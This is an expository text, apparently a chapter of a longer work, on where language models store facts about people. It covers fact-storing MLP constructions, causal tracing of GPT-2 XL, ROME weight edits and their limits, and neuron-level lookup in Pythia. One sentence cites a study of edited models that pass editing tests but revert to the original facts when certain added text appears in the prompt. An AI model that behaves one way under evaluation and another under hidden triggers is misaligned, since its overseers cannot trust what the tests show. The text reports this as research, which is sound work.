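$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now returns $(0, 1)$ for Darwin, as intended, and still returns $(1, 0)$ for Wallace.

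Two Victorian naturalists would probably produce similar activity, however. Suppose that Wallace's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with Darwin's by 0.6. A different matrix is then needed to return $(1, 0)$ for both men, but the edit adds exactly the same change:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.5\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

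Darwin's output is again $(0, 1)$, but Wallace's is now $(0.4, 0.6)$. The layer now outputs mostly "musician" for Wallace too, although the edit was meant to change only Darwin's output. Wallace's output changed 0.6 times as much as Darwin's.

The matrix $C$ can prevent this when there are few keys. If Darwin's and Wallace's keys were the only two in the layer, $C^{-1}k_*$ would be $(1, -0.75)$. This is perpendicular to Wallace's key, so the edit would leave Wallace's output at $(1, 0)$. In a layer with more keys than neurons, no direction can be perpendicular to all the other keys, so the formula can only keep the total damage small.

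### What removing one neuron would do

The two versions use the same arithmetic. Multiplying $W$ by a key scales each column of $W$ by one neuron's activation and adds up the results, and each column is that neuron's value in Geva and colleagues' sense. The versions differ in how many neurons a name is supposed to activate. If one neuron responded only to Darwin and no other neuron responded to him, his key would have a single non-zero entry and the two versions would be the same.

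Removing a neuron can help test whether a fact is stored in one neuron or spread across many. If one neuron stores the fact, removing it should destroy that fact and leave most others intact. If the fact is spread across many neurons, removing one should slightly weaken many facts, each in proportion to how active that neuron is in the fact's key. Suppose Darwin's name activates 1,000 neurons, and each supplies an equal share of the support for "Shrewsbury". Removing one would reduce that support by 0.1 per cent, and the answer would almost certainly stay the same.

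The tiny layer with overlapping keys shows both effects. Before the edit, if we remove its first neuron, the layer's support for biology falls from 1 to 0 for Darwin, because his key uses no other neuron. For Wallace, it falls from 1 to 0.4, which is still higher than its support for music.

The results of Dai and colleagues fall between the two predictions. Removing about four of BERT's neurons lowered the answer's probability far more than it would have if the fact were spread evenly across neurons, but usually not to zero. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that suppressing certain single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B erased recall about one entity but not others, so how concentrated facts are may vary between models and between the people the facts are about.

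Even a clear result of this kind would not show that the neuron stores the facts, because the neuron might only respond to the name and activate other neurons that store the birthplace and the profession.

### Networks built to store facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University's Hazy Research lab, calculated weights that make an MLP layer store a chosen list of facts. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, they count a fact as stored if the layer's output for a key has a higher dot product with the correct value than with any other value. A language model chooses its next token in much the same way.

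There is a minimum size for any such network. With $|K|$ keys and $|V|$ possible values there are $|V|^{|K|}$ different lists of facts, and the weights must be able to distinguish all of them. This takes $|K| \log_2 |V|$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights $N_w$ must therefore grow at least as fast as

$$N_w = \Omega(|K| \log |V|)$$

Storing the birthplaces of 100,000 people takes about 764,000 bits if each birthplace is one of 200 cities. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per weight in well-trained models, so roughly 380,000 weights would be enough.

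The simplest construction that Dugan and colleagues consider uses as many neurons as facts. If the vectors in the residual stream have 1,000 entries, storing the birthplaces this way would take at least 100 million weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *MLPs are Hebbians* that storing facts in individual neurons cannot explain why trained models are so efficient. This argument is weaker against one neuron per person than against one neuron per fact, because a single value vector could carry several of a person's attributes.

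Dugan and colleagues built a layer that needs fewer weights, using an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each key into a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. They choose some of the encoder's weights at random and solve linear equations for the rest. The decoder uses a random matrix to expand the code into a vector that is closer to the right value than to any other. For well-separated values, the number of weights grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum. The design needed between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction, but networks trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer than this design.

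Garcia and colleagues found a simpler recipe, which requires no training and no equations to solve. They fill two matrices $A$ and $G$ with random numbers and define the neurons' activations as $\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The output matrix is then a sum with one term per fact:

$$B = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

Here $v_{f(i)}$ is the correct value for key $k_i$. Memories that store pairs by adding up products in this way are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. When a key enters the layer, every stored value contributes to the output in proportion to the similarity $S(k_t, k_i) = \phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$ between its own key and the one that entered. The lead of the correct value over a competitor $v_j$ is

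$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_{f(i)} - v_j)\cdot v_{f(i)}\; S(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i} (v_{f(i)} - v_j)\cdot v_{f(t)}\; S(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Cross-talk is the kind of interference that turned Wallace into a musician, added up over all the other facts. For $F$ facts whose keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest lead is at least

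$$1 - c\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $c$ a constant. The layer has a few times $md$ weights, so it can store all the facts as long as its size grows in proportion to $F \log F$, which again matches the minimum. Keys or values that cluster together, as they do in real language models, raise the cost. The most efficient variant still needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network.

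These layers also work inside a small transformer. In one test, the model reads a string of meaningless tokens containing one key and has to produce the matching value at the end. The attention heads pass on a slightly distorted copy of the key, so the correct value must score well above the others. In another test, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on facts about books and their authors, then replaced its MLP layer with one in which 10 per cent of the facts were different. The model almost always gave the new answers without further training.

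These results prove that MLP layers can store facts efficiently in a distributed form, but trained models may do it differently. Many designs could scale at the same rate, and trained MLPs are still more efficient, which suggests that training finds something better than either construction. The tests also removed options that a real model has. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a blog post about the first construction, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain that they removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP layer, and froze parts of the attention mechanism so that it could not store facts itself. Each key in the main recall test had only one value, whereas Darwin's name has to lead to a birthplace, a profession and a theory. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, lists how pretrained models store facts among its open questions.

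Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer, trained or not, can be rewritten exactly as a Hebbian memory of a sufficiently varied set of its own inputs and outputs. The result helps calculate capacity, but it can't be used to distinguish recalling facts from modelling a person's mind, because it would also hold for a layer that helped predict which drawer Darwin will open.

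## Causal tracing and what editing a fact shows

Researchers can build MLP layers that store facts, but this does not show where a trained language model stores a fact such as Darwin's birthplace. To find out, Meng and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-2 XL. They used causal tracing to find the internal states that carry a fact while the model runs, then rewrote weights at the location the traces indicated and checked whether the model's answer changed. Both experiments gave clear results, but later work has shown that a successful rewrite is much weaker evidence of where the fact was stored than it first appeared.

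### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "Charles Darwin's birthplace was". The experimenter saves the vector at every token position and layer, and notes the probability of "Shrewsbury".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens in "Charles Darwin". The model can still tell that the prompt asks for a birthplace, but it has lost much of the information about whose, so the probability of "Shrewsbury" falls.
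3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and damaged vectors.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid that shows how much each state helps to bring the answer back. If $o$ is the correct answer, the total effect is the probability that the noise removes:

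$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The indirect effect of a state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose the probability of "Shrewsbury" is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and that restoring the layer-15 vector at "Darwin" raises it to 0.60. The total effect is 0.80 and the vector's indirect effect is 0.50, so restoring this one vector recovers 62.5 per cent of the probability that the noise removed. The vector at layer 16 might also have an indirect effect of 0.50, because the same information passes through both layers. Indirect effects therefore do not add up to the total effect, and a trace cannot be used to assign each layer a share of the fact.

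Some large effects are trivial. For example, restoring the last vector at the last position always brings back the full clean probability, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Effects from restoring intermediate states are informative because they were not guaranteed.

### What the traces of GPT-2 XL found

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts, using ten noise samples for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted runs, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The clean figure is low partly because they let the model continue each text and accepted a fact if the right answer appeared before any other capitalised word. Some of the correct answers may therefore be guesses of the kind that Saynova and colleagues later filtered out.

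Two regions of the grid had strong effects. One, as expected, was at the end of the prompt in the last layers. The other was a new finding, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 of the model's 48, nearly half of the total effect. Restoring the state at the name's last token in the most effective layer for each fact raised the answer's average probability to 19.5 per cent, an effect of about 11 points. The best layer evidently varies from fact to fact, which the layer-by-layer average doesn't show.

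The vector at layer 15 contains the output of every earlier layer, so we can't tell from its effect which components produced the useful information. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention layers. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers had the larger effect.

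These figures still leave two possibilities. The middle MLP layers might add facts about the person, or they might only pass on something that the vector already contained. Meng and colleagues distinguished between them by severing the MLP layers:

1. They recorded what each MLP layer adds at the last token of the name during the corrupted run.
2. They restored a clean vector at that token, as before, but forced the MLP layers there to keep adding their recorded, corrupted outputs.
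3. They compared the effect of the restored vector with its effect when the MLP layers could respond to it.

With the MLP layers severed, clean vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing the attention layers instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that an early vector identifies Darwin but does not yet contain "Shrewsbury" and is useful only after the middle MLP layers process it, while a vector in the higher layers already contains what those MLP layers supply. This is better evidence for a lookup in the MLP layers than the 6.6 points, because it compares the same restored vector with and without those layers working. However, the frozen outputs come from a run on a damaged name, so they may add wrong information about someone else as well as leaving out the right information about Darwin.

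Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at the last token of the name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

The basic pattern also appears in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers at the name's last token had a more visible role in both. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the traces and the severing test in Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two regions in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

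### Choices that change a trace

The noise has to be strong enough to stop the model from giving the right answer. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's token vectors. When they tried much weaker noise, about equal to the natural spread of those vectors, the total effect became very small, leaving little to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that a model can sometimes still answer correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker than the original setting.

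Strong noise has a different drawback, since it produces vectors that never occurred in training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 prompt pairs and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping, where it hardly stood out.

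Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise disrupts the model's computation as well as hiding the subject. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally place 58 per cent of their attention on "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the heads switch to "John", which is now the correct answer. If noise is added to the second "John" instead, the heads place 26 per cent of their attention on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

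The experimenter also chooses which tokens to damage with noise. Meng and colleagues worried that the last token of the name might stand out only because it was the last one damaged, so they also added noise to the token after it. The effects shrank somewhat, but the last token of the name still stood out.

The width of the restored window matters more. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers and found only a weak peak around layer 15. Restoring three neighbouring layers together had 1.40 times the summed effect of restoring each one alone. The ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten. A window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, a peak plotted at layer 17 with a ten-layer window measures the effect of restoring all ten layers together.

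The results also depend on how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers, using noise and a five-layer window. The last token of the subject had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. They prefer the raw scores because a probability that the damage has already pushed close to zero can hardly fall further, which can hide components that make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer them also because the same change in score can change a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it starts.

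Finally, the result can depend on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. They examined only a handful of facts, and the peaks fell in the same general region, but the variation is a good reason not to name a single layer as the place where a fact is stored.

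### Rewriting a fact as a test of storage

Causal tracing intervenes on the vectors of one run, but Meng and colleagues wanted to know whether the facts were stored in the weights of the MLP layers they had found. They reasoned that if a middle layer stores facts as key-value pairs, they should be able to write a new fact into it. Their method, ROME, does this with a rank-one change to the layer's output matrix.

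To make a model describe Pierre Curie as a physician, for example, ROME needs a key that represents him and a value that leads the model to answer "medicine". For the key, it averages the layer's neuron activations at the last token of "Pierre Curie" over short random texts that end with the name. For the value, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model predict "medicine" when the layer outputs that vector at the same token. A penalty discourages values that change what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", so that the model still identifies him as the same person.

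After this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, just as it had before the edit. Four other editing methods either failed to make the model consistently describe Curie as a physician or changed Millikan's field too.

Meng and colleagues repeated the test with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact and scored the results in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is tested with prompts about similar subjects for whom the old answer is correct. It is the share of these prompts where the old answer is still more probable than the false one.

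| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME scored 75.4 per cent on specificity, only 2.7 points below the unedited model's 78.1. The edit rarely made the model apply the new fact to other people or places. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the answers for many similar subjects, and when the size of its changes was limited, the model's recall of the new fact depended on the wording of the prompt. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from limited fine-tuning and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

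Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They took this agreement to confirm that the traced layers store the facts.

### Why the best layer to edit is not the traced one

The agreement was between averages, so it could arise even if the trace for any particular fact was no help in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact.

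They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, as a fraction of the probability that noise had removed. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, trying nine of the model's 28 layers, and calculated a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

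The score is 1 if the edit raises the probability of the false answer to 1, and 0 if the edit changes nothing. For example, if the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80, the score is the actual rise (0.60) divided by the largest possible rise (0.80), or 0.75.

Hase and colleagues found that facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there with ROME (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. If ROME works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, these correlations should be positive. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked.

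The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those two figures make the test look more decisive than it was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers to predict, and the failure of edits at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. The other checks are more persuasive. With reworded prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation, the tracing effect added just 2.4 points. In 74 cases the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, so the fact seemed to be stored only there, but the effect still added only 0.2 points to the prediction of rewrite scores. Hase and colleagues got the same overall result with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset,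 and with a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others: restoring the answer the model gives when the name is noised, erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the true answer even when the name is noised. The last closely resembles causal tracing and has no practical use. It was the only one with a noticeable link to the traces, and even there the tracing effect added at most 3.2 points.

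Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the vectors carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can change the model's answer. The best place to change an answer need not be the place that normally produces it, so a successful edit adds little support to a trace. They still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token.

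Researchers still use traces to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for instance, traced six models and edited the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect in each. Editing layers chosen this way may work well on average, but the results of Hase and colleagues mean that successful edits can't show that the facts were stored there.

### Overriding a fact without removing it

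An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that the new signal overrides information that other layers gather: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues find it surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. The two papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT for opposite claims, one that swapping layers changes a model's behaviour very little and the other that it does great damage. A fact might also reach the output by paths through several layers.

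ROME's edit plausibly overrides the stored fact rather than replacing it, because ROME searches for any vector that forces the desired answer, and that vector need not resemble what the layer added before. Benz and colleagues give an example with Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, a token suggesting South Africa first appeared among the model's ten most likely tokens at layer 39, and "South" became the most likely token at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 to make the answer Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token by layer 24. If the edit had replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

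Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested overriding on a large scale by looking for a single set of positions in the edited weight matrix that would undo many different edits when the weights there were set to zero. They trained this mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 edits of other facts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 per cent of the edited layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the inserted one in 82 per cent of the test cases. The model's top prediction matched its prediction before the edit in 77 per cent. The original answer became more probable than the inserted one in 79 per cent of cases in the 3-billion-weight LLaMA-3.2 and 68 per cent in Qwen2.5, where the mask zeroed 15.3 per cent of the weights.

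The mask was the same for every fact, so it could not have supplied the old answers. The model must still have contained them, or at least whatever it used to guess them. About 90 per cent of the edited layer's weights remained in place, so an old fact could have survived in that layer, in other layers, or in both.

Holmov and colleagues also measured how edits take effect. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer raised the new answer's score by 4.55, compared with 0.13 for an original fact. Attention heads in later layers then brought far more of the inserted answer to the output, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. Inserted answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers in the unedited model. Because an inserted fact produces an unusually strong signal, it is a poor guide to how GPT-2 XL normally stores a fact about Pierre Curie.

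An edited model can return to its old answer without any further change to its weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes models that pass the standard editing tests almost perfectly but go back to the original fact when the prompt contains certain additional text. This happened with several editing methods, including some newer than ROME.

ROME still supports the narrower conclusion that a change to one MLP layer, keyed to the last token of a person's name, can make a model treat a new attribute as belonging to that person across many wordings. The change mostly affects that person alone. Information about a person can therefore enter the network there, and later layers will use it. The severing test is better evidence than ROME's scores on the separate question of whether the person's original attributes enter there.

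### What a trace of a fact about a person supports

If a trace of "Charles Darwin's birthplace was" shows a strong effect at "Darwin" in the middle layers, then for this model and prompt, the vectors there carry enough information about Darwin to restore much of the probability of "Shrewsbury" when the name is damaged. This doesn't show that the layer with the strongest effect stores his birthplace, because the restored vector also contains whatever earlier layers have added.

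The trace also doesn't show that those vectors are necessary for recall. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a clean state in a damaged run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back, while putting a damaged state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. If either of two components can supply "Shrewsbury" on its own, restoring either will appear to help, but damaging only one will leave the answer intact. If both are needed, damaging either will spoil the answer, but restoring only one will achieve nothing. An experimenter therefore has to run both tests before claiming that recall depends on a state.

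A causal trace measures different things depending on how the name is damaged. Noise hides everything about the name at once, including that it belongs to a man and sounds English. Replacing Darwin with Alfred Russel Wallace would preserve most of what the two Victorian naturalists have in common, so any effect would more probably reflect what the model knows about Darwin in particular. Neither method would find components that respond in the same way to every name, such as one that makes the model answer with a place.

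Individual traces can reveal guesses that an average would hide. Meng and colleagues traced a prompt about where Madame de Montesson, an eighteenth-century Frenchwoman, died. The decisive token was "Madame", while the last token of her name had little effect, so GPT-2 XL was probably inferring a French city from a French title. In another case, no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. A strong effect at the last token of the full name is more consistent with recall. However, a surname that hints at the answer could also produce this effect, so the fact should first pass tests such as PRISM.

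This kind of trace also helps, within limits, to separate recall from active modelling. The answer about Darwin's beetle hardly depends on his name, so replacing the name throughout the story should produce a total effect close to zero, leaving nothing for a trace to restore. If changing the name sharply lowers the probability of an answer, the answer depends on something the model associates with that person.

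That dependence is what we would expect from recall, but it doesn't rule out modelling. To work out what Darwin would have said about a question he never discussed, a model would presumably also have to retrieve facts about him at his name, so a trace would show a strong effect there too. The trace shows that information from the name reached the answer, but not whether later layers copied that information or reasoned from it.

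## How a name becomes a set of facts about its bearer

Causal tracing shows that the model's answer depends on information in the vector at the last token of a person's name. At first this vector represents little more than a piece of a name, but the early layers add many things that the model associates with the person. Researchers call this process enrichment. When the name comes before the question, enrichment can't depend on the question.

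### Joining the parts of a name

A model receives "Michael Jordan" as at least two tokens, and no single token is enough to identify the basketball player. Less common names break into more tokens. GPT-2, for example, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Only the last token's position can draw on all the tokens in the name, so the model has to put the name together there.

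Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 does this with ordinary words. They split words that the model normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". The model rebuilt some split words well and others badly, so the researchers could copy internal vectors from a successful run into a failed one.

Some pairs of words shared their second piece, such as "po-or" and "err-or", so only attention could bring the difference between them to the last position. For these pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap between the failed run and the successful one. Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention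 evidently brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, where the MLP layer combines it with information about the last piece.

Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. They could not test whether names work the same way, because their method compares each word with a single-token version of it, which most names lack.

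### Counting the attributes at a name

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the last token of a name comes to represent, using the logit lens to read that token's vectors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For Joe Montana, an American football quarterback, the highest-scoring tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "throws" and "retired".

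To measure this across many subjects, they needed a list of words connected with each one. They searched Wikipedia for up to 100 relevant paragraphs and kept those that contained the subject's exact name in the text or title. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and very short fragments. For GPT-2 XL, this left an average of 1,154 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in the subject's list:

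$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

Here $T_{50}$ contains the 50 tokens and $A_s$ is the list for subject $s$. If 25 of the tokens for Joe Montana are in his list, the rate is 50 per cent. Tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give a rate of about 2 per cent.

The rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at this token than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. The rate for the average of the name's initial token vectors was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

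Geva and colleagues then looked for the components that add the attributes. They set the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP or attention layers to zero at the last token of the name and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent. If 25 of the 50 tokens had been in the list, an 88 per cent fall would leave about three. Zeroing ten layers may also do some general damage, but this would explain the difference only if zeroing MLP layers did far more damage than zeroing attention layers.

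A model can have a high attributes rate without recalling true facts. GPT-2 XL's tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier included "Oilers" and "Rangers", two of his teams, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", for which he never played. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, "Thailand" and "Bangkok" appeared alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The measure counts words that occur near the name in Wikipedia, which can easily include rival teams. Some of the words may also be guesses based on the name, since Geva and colleagues took their subjects from the same 1,209 CounterFact facts in which Saynova and colleagues later found many possible shortcuts.

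The most active MLP neurons also suggest that the layers add general topics as well as particular facts. A neuron in layer 4 that was active for the composer Leonard Bernstein promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". One in layer 10 that was active for the English footballer Mark Walters promoted "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", terms from other sports.

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so part of the rise could be an artefact of the method. But later layers do use what the early ones add. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the name's vector, those layers produced the right attribute up to 50 per cent less often.

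### The sports of 1,500 athletes

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how MLP layers perform this lookup. They studied one kind of fact, the sports that athletes play, in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could name the sports of many athletes.

Google DeepMind used 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave the golfer Tiger Woods and his sport as an example, then named an athlete and stopped just before the sport. An athlete was included only if the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. With three sports, a model that guessed at random about 1,000 unknown athletes would get about 333 right. The threshold excludes some of these lucky guesses, but probably not all.

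The team split recall into three stages. First, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines information from the name's tokens at the name's last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the result into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the person's sport. Finally, a few attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

One of those heads, number 20 in layer 16, provided a classifier that needed no training. Its matrix $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding matrix together give a score for each sport directly from the vector $x$ at the last token of the name:

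$$\text{score}(\text{sport}) = (x - \bar{x})\, W_{OV}\, u_{\text{sport}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector over all the athletes and $u_{\text{sport}}$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". Unlike the directions of a trained probe, these come from the weights of a head that the model uses to answer. At layer 16 the classifier named the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes. By layer 6 it was already right for about 90 per cent.

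The researchers then removed most of the network, replacing the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages so that only MLP layers could process the assembled name. The five MLP layers, with their original weights and the head's directions as the classifier, got 86 per cent of the sports right, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. But removing attention in layer 0 or 1 had what the team calls a catastrophic effect.

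For two-token names, the input to the five layers is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. The team tested this by fixing the attention from the surname to the first name at the same level for every athlete, and accuracy hardly fell.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

A sum of name parts does not contain enough structure for a linear classifier to read off the sport. Suppose the basketball score of a name is the first name's score plus the surname's. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but swapping their surnames leaves the total unchanged:

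$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players have positive scores, at least one of the swapped names must too. The MLP layers must therefore respond to the combination of names, which they can do because their neurons are non-linear. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\, m + j - 1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan, is active only when both names are present.

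One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team's *single-step* hypothesis was that each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but other neurons would not, so the sum of their outputs would drown out the error. Each neuron would take the raw name as input and add every fact about the athlete in one step, with the five layers working in parallel.

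Google DeepMind's tests found three pieces of evidence against this hypothesis. One was that blocking the direct effect of one MLP layer on another made the model's predictions worse, especially when the blocked signal came from layer 2, so the layers build on each other's results.

The team also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the model's recall of nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact had almost no correlation with its effect on the others, which suggests that the same neurons don't supply all the facts. The one exception was a correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

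Finally, they measured where the response to the combination of names first appears. For a neuron's activation $E$, they calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) + E(\text{other, other})$$

The last three terms are averages over names that share only the first name, only the surname, or neither with the athlete. The result is zero if the effects of the two names add up, and positive if the neuron responds especially to the pair. For the median athlete, only about 23 per cent of the effect on head 20 came from neurons that created this response themselves. Much of the rest came from neurons that passed on a combination computed earlier. The team warns that this calculation involved several subjective choices, so the blocking experiment is more straightforward evidence.

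They called their alternative *hash and lookup*. In this account, the early MLP layers scramble the summed name into a pattern almost unrelated to any other name's. "Michael Jordan" would no longer resemble "Michael Smith", so later layers could look up each person without confusing them. The scrambling would work on any name, known or unknown, and would add no information about the sport.

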